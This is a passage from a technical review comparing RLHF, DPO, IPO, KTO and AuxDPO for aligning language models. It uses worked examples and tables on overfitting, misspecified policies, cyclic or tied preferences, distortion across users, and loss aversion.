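In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because the reward model's best-fitting gap is also infinite. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. Suppose the gap is 2 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. RLHF's best policy then gives the preferred response a probability of 98% if beta is 0.5 and 73% if beta is 2, so beta works as intended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting the reward model in this way is crucial to RLHF's robustness, and that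 DPO loses this protection by not training a reward model. Developers can limit the damage by stopping DPO early, but then the stopping point, rather than beta, determines how far the policy moves.

### IPO: a target that stays finite

To fix this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write both methods as special cases of one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

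Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, which gives RLHF's objective. But log-odds exaggerate differences near certainty. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and the gain from reaching 100% is infinite.

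Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the probability as it is, so $\Psi(q) = q$. The reward of a response becomes $g(y)$, its chance of beating a random response from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1. The formula for the best policy still applies with $g$ in place of the reward, so the optimum satisfies

$$\ell_{\pi}(x,y_1) - \ell_{\pi}(x,y_2) = \frac{g(y_1)-g(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Nobody knows $g$, but it's possible to train on individual labels instead. Each labelled pair supplies two targets for the gap between the log-ratios: $1/\beta$ when the preferred response comes first, and 0 when the order is reversed. If the two responses were sampled independently from $\mu$, fitting these crude targets by least squares leads to the same policy as fitting the true ones. The average of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between them, so the loss simplifies to

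$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\ell_{\pi}(x,y_w) - \ell_{\pi}(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. A pair with log-ratios of +5 and −15 has a gap of 20, which DPO would still widen, though slowly, while IPO would reduce it toward 5.

The table shows how likely each method's best policy is to produce the preferred response when there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a 50% probability.

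| Beta | DPO, 80% of labels agree | DPO, all agree | IPO, 80% agree | IPO, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 100% | 65% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 54% | 56% |

The same beta restrains IPO more than DPO because IPO's rewards are smaller, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for each method. Going from 80% agreement to unanimity changes IPO's policy slightly, but it moves DPO's policy, with beta at 2, from a mild preference to certainty.

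Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations. With three possible responses and one label for each pair, DPO ended up always giving the response that had won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. They ran no tests on language models.

Later comparisons of IPO and DPO on language models are mixed. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. IPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% and DPO's was 24.6%. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. IPO scored 31.7% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and DPO scored 27.1%. DPO's overfitting may often be mild in practice, since developers seldom train to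 convergence.

IPO doesn't restore the equivalence with classic RLHF either, because it maximises a different quantity. It also needs data that cover the responses. If the dataset leaves one out, IPO's loss fixes only the ratio between the others' probabilities and allows infinitely many policies, much as DPO's does in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. IPO's aim changes when it compares freshly generated responses. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed that this online version amounts to using self-play to find a Nash equilibrium, roughly a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

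### When the policy can't represent the optimum

Even with unlimited labels and people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO can go wrong. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so it can't represent every policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then projects the true reward onto the implicit rewards that the network can express. It picks the ones that minimise

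$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big),$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair occurs. If the network can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts decide which errors DPO tolerates.

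Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, in that order. Training starts at $t = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Responses 1 and 2 both have higher rewards than response 3, but the policy can't make both more likely than response 3, because raising the probability of one always lowers the probability of the other.

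Suppose nearly all the pairs compare responses 1 and 3. The true gap between their rewards is 1, and the gap between their implicit rewards is $\beta t$. With beta at 2, DPO therefore moves $t$ to 0.5. This makes response 1 more likely, as the data suggest, but takes probability from response 2, the best of the three. The average reward falls to

$$\frac{2e^{0.5} + 3e^{-0.5} + 1}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5} + 1} \approx 1.88.$$

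Other mixtures of pairs give very different policies, as the table shows for the same beta.

| Training | $t$ | Probability of response 2 | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only pairs of 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 19% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| DPO, only pairs of 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 42% | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| DPO, only pairs of 2 and 3 | −1 | 67% | 2.42 | 1.89 |
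| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 45% | 2.13 | 2.06 |

Pairs of 2 and 3 cause the opposite mistake. The average reward rises, but the policy drifts so far that it scores worse on RLHF's objective than it did before training. In this example, training on equal numbers of each pair brings DPO close to RLHF's result.

If RLHF has an accurate reward model and optimises properly, it can't lower the average reward below the reference model's. The penalty is zero at the reference model, so any policy that does at least as well on the objective must earn at least as much reward. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reward model is wrong.

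Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, so that the policy alone no longer has to fit every preference. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would leave RLHF's best policy the same, at least for small moves away from the reference model. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore have equal offsets. An offset of 1.5 for both, together with $t = -0.25$, gives total rewards of 1, 2 and 0. These have the same gaps as the true rewards, so AuxDPO arrives at $t = -0.25$ whichever pairs are most common. RLHF's optimum is −0.33, and the small difference comes from the small-move approximation.

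The tests used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO picked the better of two responses more accurately than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, training data and benchmark, although IPO beat both in one of them. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when answering MMLU-Pro questions itself, after training on either UltraFeedback or part of MMLU-Pro. It scored 25.4% before this training.

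| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for a policy with little capacity. But the offsets could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs. The comparison includes no RLHF run, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO recovers what DPO loses relative to RLHF.

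### Whether the weak point is the policy or the reward model

Reward models have limited capacity too. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues compare the methods on the assumption that each has unlimited data and optimises perfectly:

- If the reward model and the policy can both represent what they need to, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum.
- If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Sampling fresh pairs for DPO doesn't always close the gap.
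- If only the reward model falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better, because it never passes the preferences through the faulty model.
- If both fall short, either can win. When they can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions using online DPO, with GPT-2-large and a safety dataset. An existing model that scores harmlessness stood in for human judgement. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and the perfect reward, while DPO did better with the strong policy and the weak reward model.

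It's harder to say which case describes a real project. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, so its reward model looks weak. But both Shi et al. and Swamy et al. argue that the policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size.

They also attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews in the original paper to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true scores.

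### A reference model that favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. By the formula for the best policy, the log-odds of writing the preferred response rather than the rejected one are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

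If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the reward may not be enough to reverse that. RLHF then produces a policy that still favours the rejected response, while DPO, according to Yang and colleagues, keeps moving the policy towards the preferred one.

A numerical example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the reference model's log-odds are −3, the reward gap is 1 and beta is 0.5. RLHF's optimum is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so the condition fails. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward gap means that 73% of people prefer the better response. DPO's loss is lowest when its implicit rewards also predict 73%. For that, beta times the change in log-odds must equal 1, so the log-odds must rise by 2, also to −1.

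| Reference log-odds | Yang and colleagues' condition | RLHF optimum | DPO optimum, 73% of labels for the better response | DPO optimum, all labels for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | fails | −1 | −1 | infinite |
| 0 | holds | 2 | 2 | infinite |

In both rows, the two methods agree when the labels reflect how people really choose and disagree when the labels are unanimous, so the condition makes no difference. To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues show that raising the log-odds above RLHF's optimum lowers DPO's loss. But they count only labels for the preferred response, and with only those labels, raising the log-odds always lowers the loss, even if the condition holds. The divergence they describe is the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already identified. A formula elsewhere in Yang and colleagues' paper gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF.

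Wills and colleagues do prove a weaker claim, that a low DPO loss guarantees high contextual preference accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which training has shifted the odds towards the response that people prefer. Both the loss and this accuracy measure improvement over the reference model. The loss can therefore reach its minimum, and the accuracy can be perfect, while the policy still gives the rejected response in a given pair a higher probability than the preferred one.

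Such cases are common. On Llama 3 8B Instruct with beta at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward moved them by only 0.2 on average. This is less alarming than it sounds, because log-odds of whole responses are a poor guide to quality. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a careful answer of 300 tokens will usually be far less probable than a poor one of ten.

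Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with a bad reference model. They made one by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses in 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting models' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 15% to 17%. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, requires a larger margin between the two responses and reached 24% to 28% from the same starting points. With the ordinary reference model and an earlier judge, its lead over DPO was much smaller, 26.6% to 25.1%. So a bad reference model clearly hurts DPO, and pushing the policy further from it helps. But the experiment didn't include RLHF, whose KL penalty would also hold its policy near the bad reference model.

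### Do implicit rewards generalise as well as explicit ones?

Methods with the same ideal solution can still learn different things from a limited set of preference pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model when the test data differ from the training data.

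Razin and colleagues found that the better type of reward model depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three runs for each. The explicit models generally did better on ordinary test pairs and on responses the researchers had paraphrased or translated into another language. When the subject was unfamiliar, as in two mathematics datasets and one of code, the implicit models did about as well or better.

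This happens because the two models compute their scores differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the other's. An implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for particular tokens. If training makes "Certainly" more likely as the first word, other openings, such as "Of course", must become less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, in some simple settings, an implicit reward model learns nothing useful about tokens missing from its training data, while an explicit one generalises correctly if its representations are well organised.

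This affects the policy as well as ranking, because a response's implicit reward rises and falls with its probability. If training raises the implicit reward of one good answer but lowers that of its paraphrases, the policy may become no more likely to give a good answer overall. RLHF also relies on the kind of generalisation that explicit reward models do better, because the policy keeps answering similar prompts in new words during training.

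Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO can need more data than RLHF. In their example, the policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Fitting a reward model can take advantage of this, giving a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$ with $n$ pairs. DPO has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference model's behaviour, which generally involves all $d$ features, and its error is at least proportional to $d/n$ however it is fitted.

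The advantage may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. With 10,000 features and similar constants in both formulas, the reward model's error would be about 40% to 70% of DPO's. The faster rate also requires an estimator that searches for the few features that matter, and the version that computers can run efficiently has a weaker guarantee. Their experiment trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs labelled for either general quality or safety. The explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one as the number of pairs fell.

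## Do people judge as these methods assume?

RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model to interpret comparisons. The model assumes that each response has one reward, that all labellers share it, and that their choices deviate from it only at random. KTO doesn't need comparisons, but its loss is based on a theory of how people feel about winning and losing money. People violate all of these assumptions to some extent, and the consequences range from a few wasted labels to a policy that serves most of its users badly.

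### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three labellers rank three answers to the same question, and each cares most about a different quality.

| Labeller cares most about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would need

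$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),$$

which is impossible. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the general point that Bradley-Terry rewards always put responses in a single order. The best-fitting rewards here are all equal, so the model predicts an even chance for every pair when the true figure is 67%. RLHF and DPO then have no reason to leave the reference model. KTO learns nothing either if the developer splits the comparisons into good and bad marks. Each answer collects three of each, and with equal weights they cancel.

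A single person can also prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For instance, accuracy might decide between A and B, and length between B and C.

Language models' preferences can also form cycles, which matters because these models now supply many of the labels. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to choose between long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of the cases that could reveal one, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, so these judges are far from random, but Gemini's rate is not negligible.

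*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives another example, from dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The study found statistically significant inconsistencies of this kind for every model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for the wording and order of the options. None of this shows how often people's judgements of chatbot responses form cycles.

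A model of preferences can represent a cycle if it scores pairs instead of single responses. The score only has to change sign when the two responses swap places, so A over B, B over C and C over A can all score +1. But in such a cycle no response is the best, so developers can't simply aim to maximise a reward. They need another aim, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is the aim of the online version of IPO.

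### Pairs with no winner

The Bradley-Terry model has no ties, so two equally good translations must still produce a winner and a loser. Developers usually discard such pairs. The Llama 3 team, for example, kept only the pairs in which labellers had rated one response better or significantly better.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested how keeping near-ties in the training data affects DPO. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie. Adding the near-ties made the translations worse at almost every level of drift from the reference model, but also kept the policy closer to that model. The second effect is expected in theory, because when labels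 split evenly between two responses, DPO's best policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

They then replaced Bradley-Terry with older models that allow ties. In one of these, by Rao and Kupper, a judge names a winner only if the difference seems larger than a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \alpha\big).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, or about 1.1, makes equally good responses tie half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 48% of the time, loses 11% and ties 42%, whereas Bradley-Terry would have it win 73% and lose 27%. Training on a pair marked as a tie pulls the two implicit rewards together. With this loss function, the researchers could add near-ties without the fall in quality. Ties are therefore a problem with a simple fix, and discarding them mostly wastes the money spent on collecting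 them.

### Noise and disagreement look alike

InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, and people's choices are hard to predict in general. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. On a sample of them, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 69% of the time. A simple statistical model that used nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness, was right 68% of the time. Some of the errors must come from the predictors, and forum votes are a rough measure of preference, so these figures don't show how much people disagree.

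Low agreement can mean that people share one taste and apply it carelessly, or that they want different things. The Bradley-Terry model attributes all of it to carelessness, and ordinary preference data can't distinguish the two. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if everyone finds the three equally good and picks at random. A policy that always gives A would be fine in the second case, but in the first it would give half its users the response they like least.

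Full rankings would distinguish these populations, because the first would produce only two of the six possible orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result that the mix of annotator types cannot be recovered from pairwise labels alone, and that recovering it requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's contractors did produce such rankings, but standard reward-model training splits them into pairs and discards the record of who made each ranking.

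### How badly a policy can serve its users

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this loss of information can cost. In their model, each user has their own value $u$ for every response, between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(\text{user prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big).$$

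The number $s$ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With $s$ at 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average value they get from the policy the method produces. This ratio is taken for the population where it is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average value that was possible.

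Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited users and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 1.08 when $s$ is 1, 2.53 when it is 5 and 5.00 when it is 10. The proof uses a minority with strong feelings. Take $s$ at 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The few who care a lot and the many who care a little then balance almost exactly, and every pair splits about 50–50. The special response is worth 0.2 to the average user and the others 0.08, but nothing in the labels singles it out. The logistic curve causes this, because it flattens out: a tenfold stronger feeling doesn't produce ten times the effect on a choice.

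RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum in this analysis, can both do much worse than this minimum. The following case, again with $s = 5$, adapts the construction in their proof.

| Users | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Nearly everyone would like C best, but the reference model almost never writes it and the limit on drift keeps it rare, so the choice is between A and B. A is worth more than six times as much as B to the average user, and 71% of users would choose A over B.

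Suppose that C appears in the data about 150 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from their comparisons with C, which both usually lose. B beats C 3.6% of the time, because a few users value it highly, and A beats C only 3.2% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, and RLHF moves the policy to the response that 97% of users find worthless. The distortion grows exponentially as people choose more decisively. In a similar example, where $s$ is 10 and the minority is one user in 5,000, it is about 500. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

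Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the same limit on drift. Here it would compare A with B directly and choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. The policy it chooses must win at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average value. When $s$ is 5, a policy can do that only if its average value to users is at least 1/2.53 of that policy's.

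These are worst cases, so they don't show how far a typical chatbot falls short. The disaster with C also requires data quite unlike what the reference model writes. When the comparisons come from the reference model itself, Gölz and colleagues have only a milder lower bound and leave open how bad RLHF can be. The result is therefore another reason to label a model's own responses, but not a reason to prefer either RLHF or DPO. It also affects how to interpret some comparisons between finished models, because the Chatbot Arena leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of user.

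### What KTO does with contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that KTO handles disagreement between people better than DPO. Their Theorem 4.3 considers a prompt with two possible responses, A and B, where a share $p > 0.5$ of the labels favours A and the rest favour B. If the reference model favours B strongly enough, DPO's best policy still gives B the higher probability, while a KTO update with equal weights raises A's probability relative to B's.

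For example, suppose that 60% prefer A, beta is 0.5 and the reference model favours B by three to one. DPO's best odds of A to B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.5} = \frac{2.25}{3} = 0.75.$$

The policy gives A 43% and B 57%, so the minority's favourite remains the more likely response. But the reference model gave A only 25%, so DPO has moved a long way towards the majority's choice. The KL penalty keeps it from moving further, and RLHF with the same beta and an accurate reward model would stop at the same point. A developer who wanted A to be more likely than B could lower beta; at the usual value of 0.1, DPO's policy gives A 95%.

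The theorem also compares different things: where DPO ends up and which way KTO sets off. DPO's updates move towards A too, until the policy reaches its optimum. A fair comparison needs KTO's optimum, and the theorem's own proof leads to it. Splitting each comparison into a good and a bad mark, and writing $\delta$ for the log-odds of A over B, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the slope of the loss is

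$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial\delta} = -\beta\lambda(2p-1)\big[\pi(B)\,s_A + \pi(A)\,s_B\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the common weight and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the positive factors that shrink for extreme examples. Everything in the brackets is positive, so the slope is negative at any finite odds. Training never reaches a point where it should stop. It keeps moving probability from B to A, ever more slowly, and in the limit B disappears.

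The table shows both optima for a range of majorities, with beta at 0.5 and the same reference model.

| Share of labels for A | Probability of A, DPO's optimum | Probability of A, KTO's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 51% | 27% | 100% |
| 60% | 43% | 100% |
| 70% | 64% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

KTO eventually drives out a response completely if even a bare majority of labels go against it, whereas DPO does so only when the labels are unanimous. Under KTO, a larger majority only speeds this up, since the slope of the loss is proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the majority's share of the labels. No value of beta prevents it. In practice, developers stop training long before the limit, so the probability left on the minority's answer depends on the length of training and the learning rate rather than on how many people wanted it.

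Whether this is good depends on why the labels conflict. If everyone really prefers A and 40% of the labels are mistakes, KTO should ignore them. But if 40% of users want B, they never get it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that KTO settles contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that the people whose preferences make up public datasets aren't representative of the population.

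The result is less drastic for genuine thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because a thumbs-up for one response no longer counts against the other. Suppose 90% of readers like A, 60% like B, both get equally many marks, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With beta at 0.5, both responses receive a net push upwards, and KTO settles at about 81% for A. B keeps the other 19% because most readers like it, but KTO would still eliminate a response that only 40% like.

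Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better. But the theorem concerns conflicting labels on one pair, and KTO does no better than DPO in the symmetric cycle of A, B and C.

### How loss averse people are

Prospect theory's loss-aversion figure of 2.25 comes from hypothetical choices made by 25 graduate students at elite American universities. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a slightly lower mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

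The estimates are spread unevenly around the mean. An earlier version of the paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), reported a median of 1.69, with 94% of estimates above 1, the point where losses and gains count equally. Narrower reviews have found less loss aversion. The pooled figure for financial lotteries was 1.31, and a review of consumers' choices between brands arrived at 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between the studies.

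Critics suspect that the design of the experiments produces part of the loss aversion they measure. If a study offers gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain is only a middling one. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that the replicators confirmed an earlier finding of loss aversion when they used the original method. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 participants, where they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

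The choice of participants matters at least as much. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average. It was accepted by 28% of a student sample and 60% of a representative sample of Americans. Economists had predicted 30% for the general population. When no loss was possible, the same representative sample was more cautious than the students, so a general taste for gambling doesn't explain the difference. Across three representative surveys, 47% to 57% of people gave gains more weight than losses, compared with 16% to 32% of students. The 25 graduate students in the 1992 study therefore came from a group in which loss aversion is more common than in the general population.

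The effect also appears outside gambles. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) ran laboratory experiments on paid work and on exchanging goods, with 1,524 participants in all. About three quarters were loss averse, and one quarter gave gains more weight than losses. In the work experiment, people chose how many lines of blurred Greek text to transcribe. The researchers then changed the chance that participants would receive $20 regardless of how much they transcribed. This affected effort, although standard economics predicts that it would not, and the effect tended to be larger in more loss-averse people. This is evidence that people judge outcomes against what they expected to get.

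People are loss-averse on average, at least in the groups researchers usually study. The strength of loss aversion varies with the task and the stakes, and a quarter to a half of people weigh gains more heavily than losses. No single value of loss aversion fits everyone, and 2.25 is a poor choice if a developer has to pick one.

### From gambles to text

Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that people judge text as they judge gambles. They ask which value curves and reference points would describe how people judge text, and how these vary between people and topics.

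A gambler sees the $100 at stake, but readers never see the log-ratio, which KTO treats as the amount gained or lost. At the start of training the log-ratio is zero for every response, so a brilliant answer and an insulting one both sit at the reference point. Later, a response that readers liked can have a log-ratio of −15 and count as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify using the log-ratio with the formula behind DPO, by which the best policy's log-ratios track the true rewards of responses to the same prompt. But that holds at the end of ideal training, whereas KTO applies its value curve throughout training.

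KTO's weights also differ from loss aversion in prospect theory, which gives extra weight to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend only on whether a response was marked good or bad, so the two schemes are the same only when every good response is above the reference point and every bad one is below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point this out and leave a closer match to future work.

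The reference point, an average over the policy's own responses, has better support. It is roughly what a reader who knew the model well would expect. Experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that expectations set reference points, although they involved wages and goods rather than chatbot replies.

### KTO works best without loss aversion

KTO's default weights are equal, which makes it loss-neutral. For unequal numbers of good examples $n_D$ and bad examples $n_U$, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

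$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

When there are equal numbers of good and bad examples, KTO's recommended settings give the good ones the same weight as the bad ones or up to 50% more. In prospect theory's terms, this is a loss aversion between 0.67 and 1, meaning that gains matter at least as much as losses, whereas experiments on people usually find averages between 1.3 and 2.25.

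They tested other weights on good examples when training Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback, keeping the weight on bad examples at 1. The second column of the table gives the loss aversion each setting implies. The SFT model scored 30.1 on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Weight on good examples | Implied loss aversion | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
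| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Halving the weight on good examples, which gives a loss aversion close to the human average in Brown and colleagues' review, cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, 16 points below the model's score before KTO training. The HumanEval score barely changed. Doubling the weight also did harm, and even a weight of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by seven points. Neutral weights worked best on this dataset. The advice to favour good examples comes from experiments on unbalanced samples of other datasets, where an effective ratio of 4 to 3 worked best.

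Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that writing good responses matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. They expect the opposite weighting might work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it would mean the right weights depend on how an evaluator scores the model rather than on how readers feel. Another possible explanation is that, with the weight on good examples at 0.5, bad examples initially push probability down twice as hard as good ones push it up, so the difference has to go to text that nobody rated.

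Loss aversion would also weaken Theorem 4.3, which guarantees a move towards the majority only for equal weights. In the earlier case where 60% prefer A, giving bad examples the classic weight of 2.25 pushes both responses down on net. By the same proof with these weights, the first update moves towards A only if the reference model favours B by less than about 3.2 to one. At three to one, KTO still moves slightly towards A, but at four to one it moves towards the minority's answer, which is worse than anything DPO does in this example.

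The S-shaped curve contributed most in the earlier ablation. KTO's logistic curve is useful because it goes flat, so extreme examples stop affecting training. That property does not come from prospect theory, because Kahneman and Tversky's curve hardly flattens. With their exponent of 0.88, its slope 100 units from the reference point is still 58% of its slope at 1 unit. With beta at 0.1, the logistic curve's slope at 100 units is 0.02% of its slope at 1 unit. Ethayarajh and colleagues adopted the logistic curve to avoid numerical trouble, and that substitution also made KTO resistant to bad labels.

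The psychology therefore explains only a small part of KTO's performance. Its clearest contribution is the reference point, which mattered less than the curve in the same ablation.

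## How stable is training?

Stable training can mean that runs finish without crashing, that small changes to the settings don't ruin them, or that the model keeps improving as training continues. DPO runs rarely crash, since there is no value model to train and no sampling loop. But the loss can fall throughout a DPO run while the model becomes less likely to write the responses people preferred.

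### Crashes and random seeds

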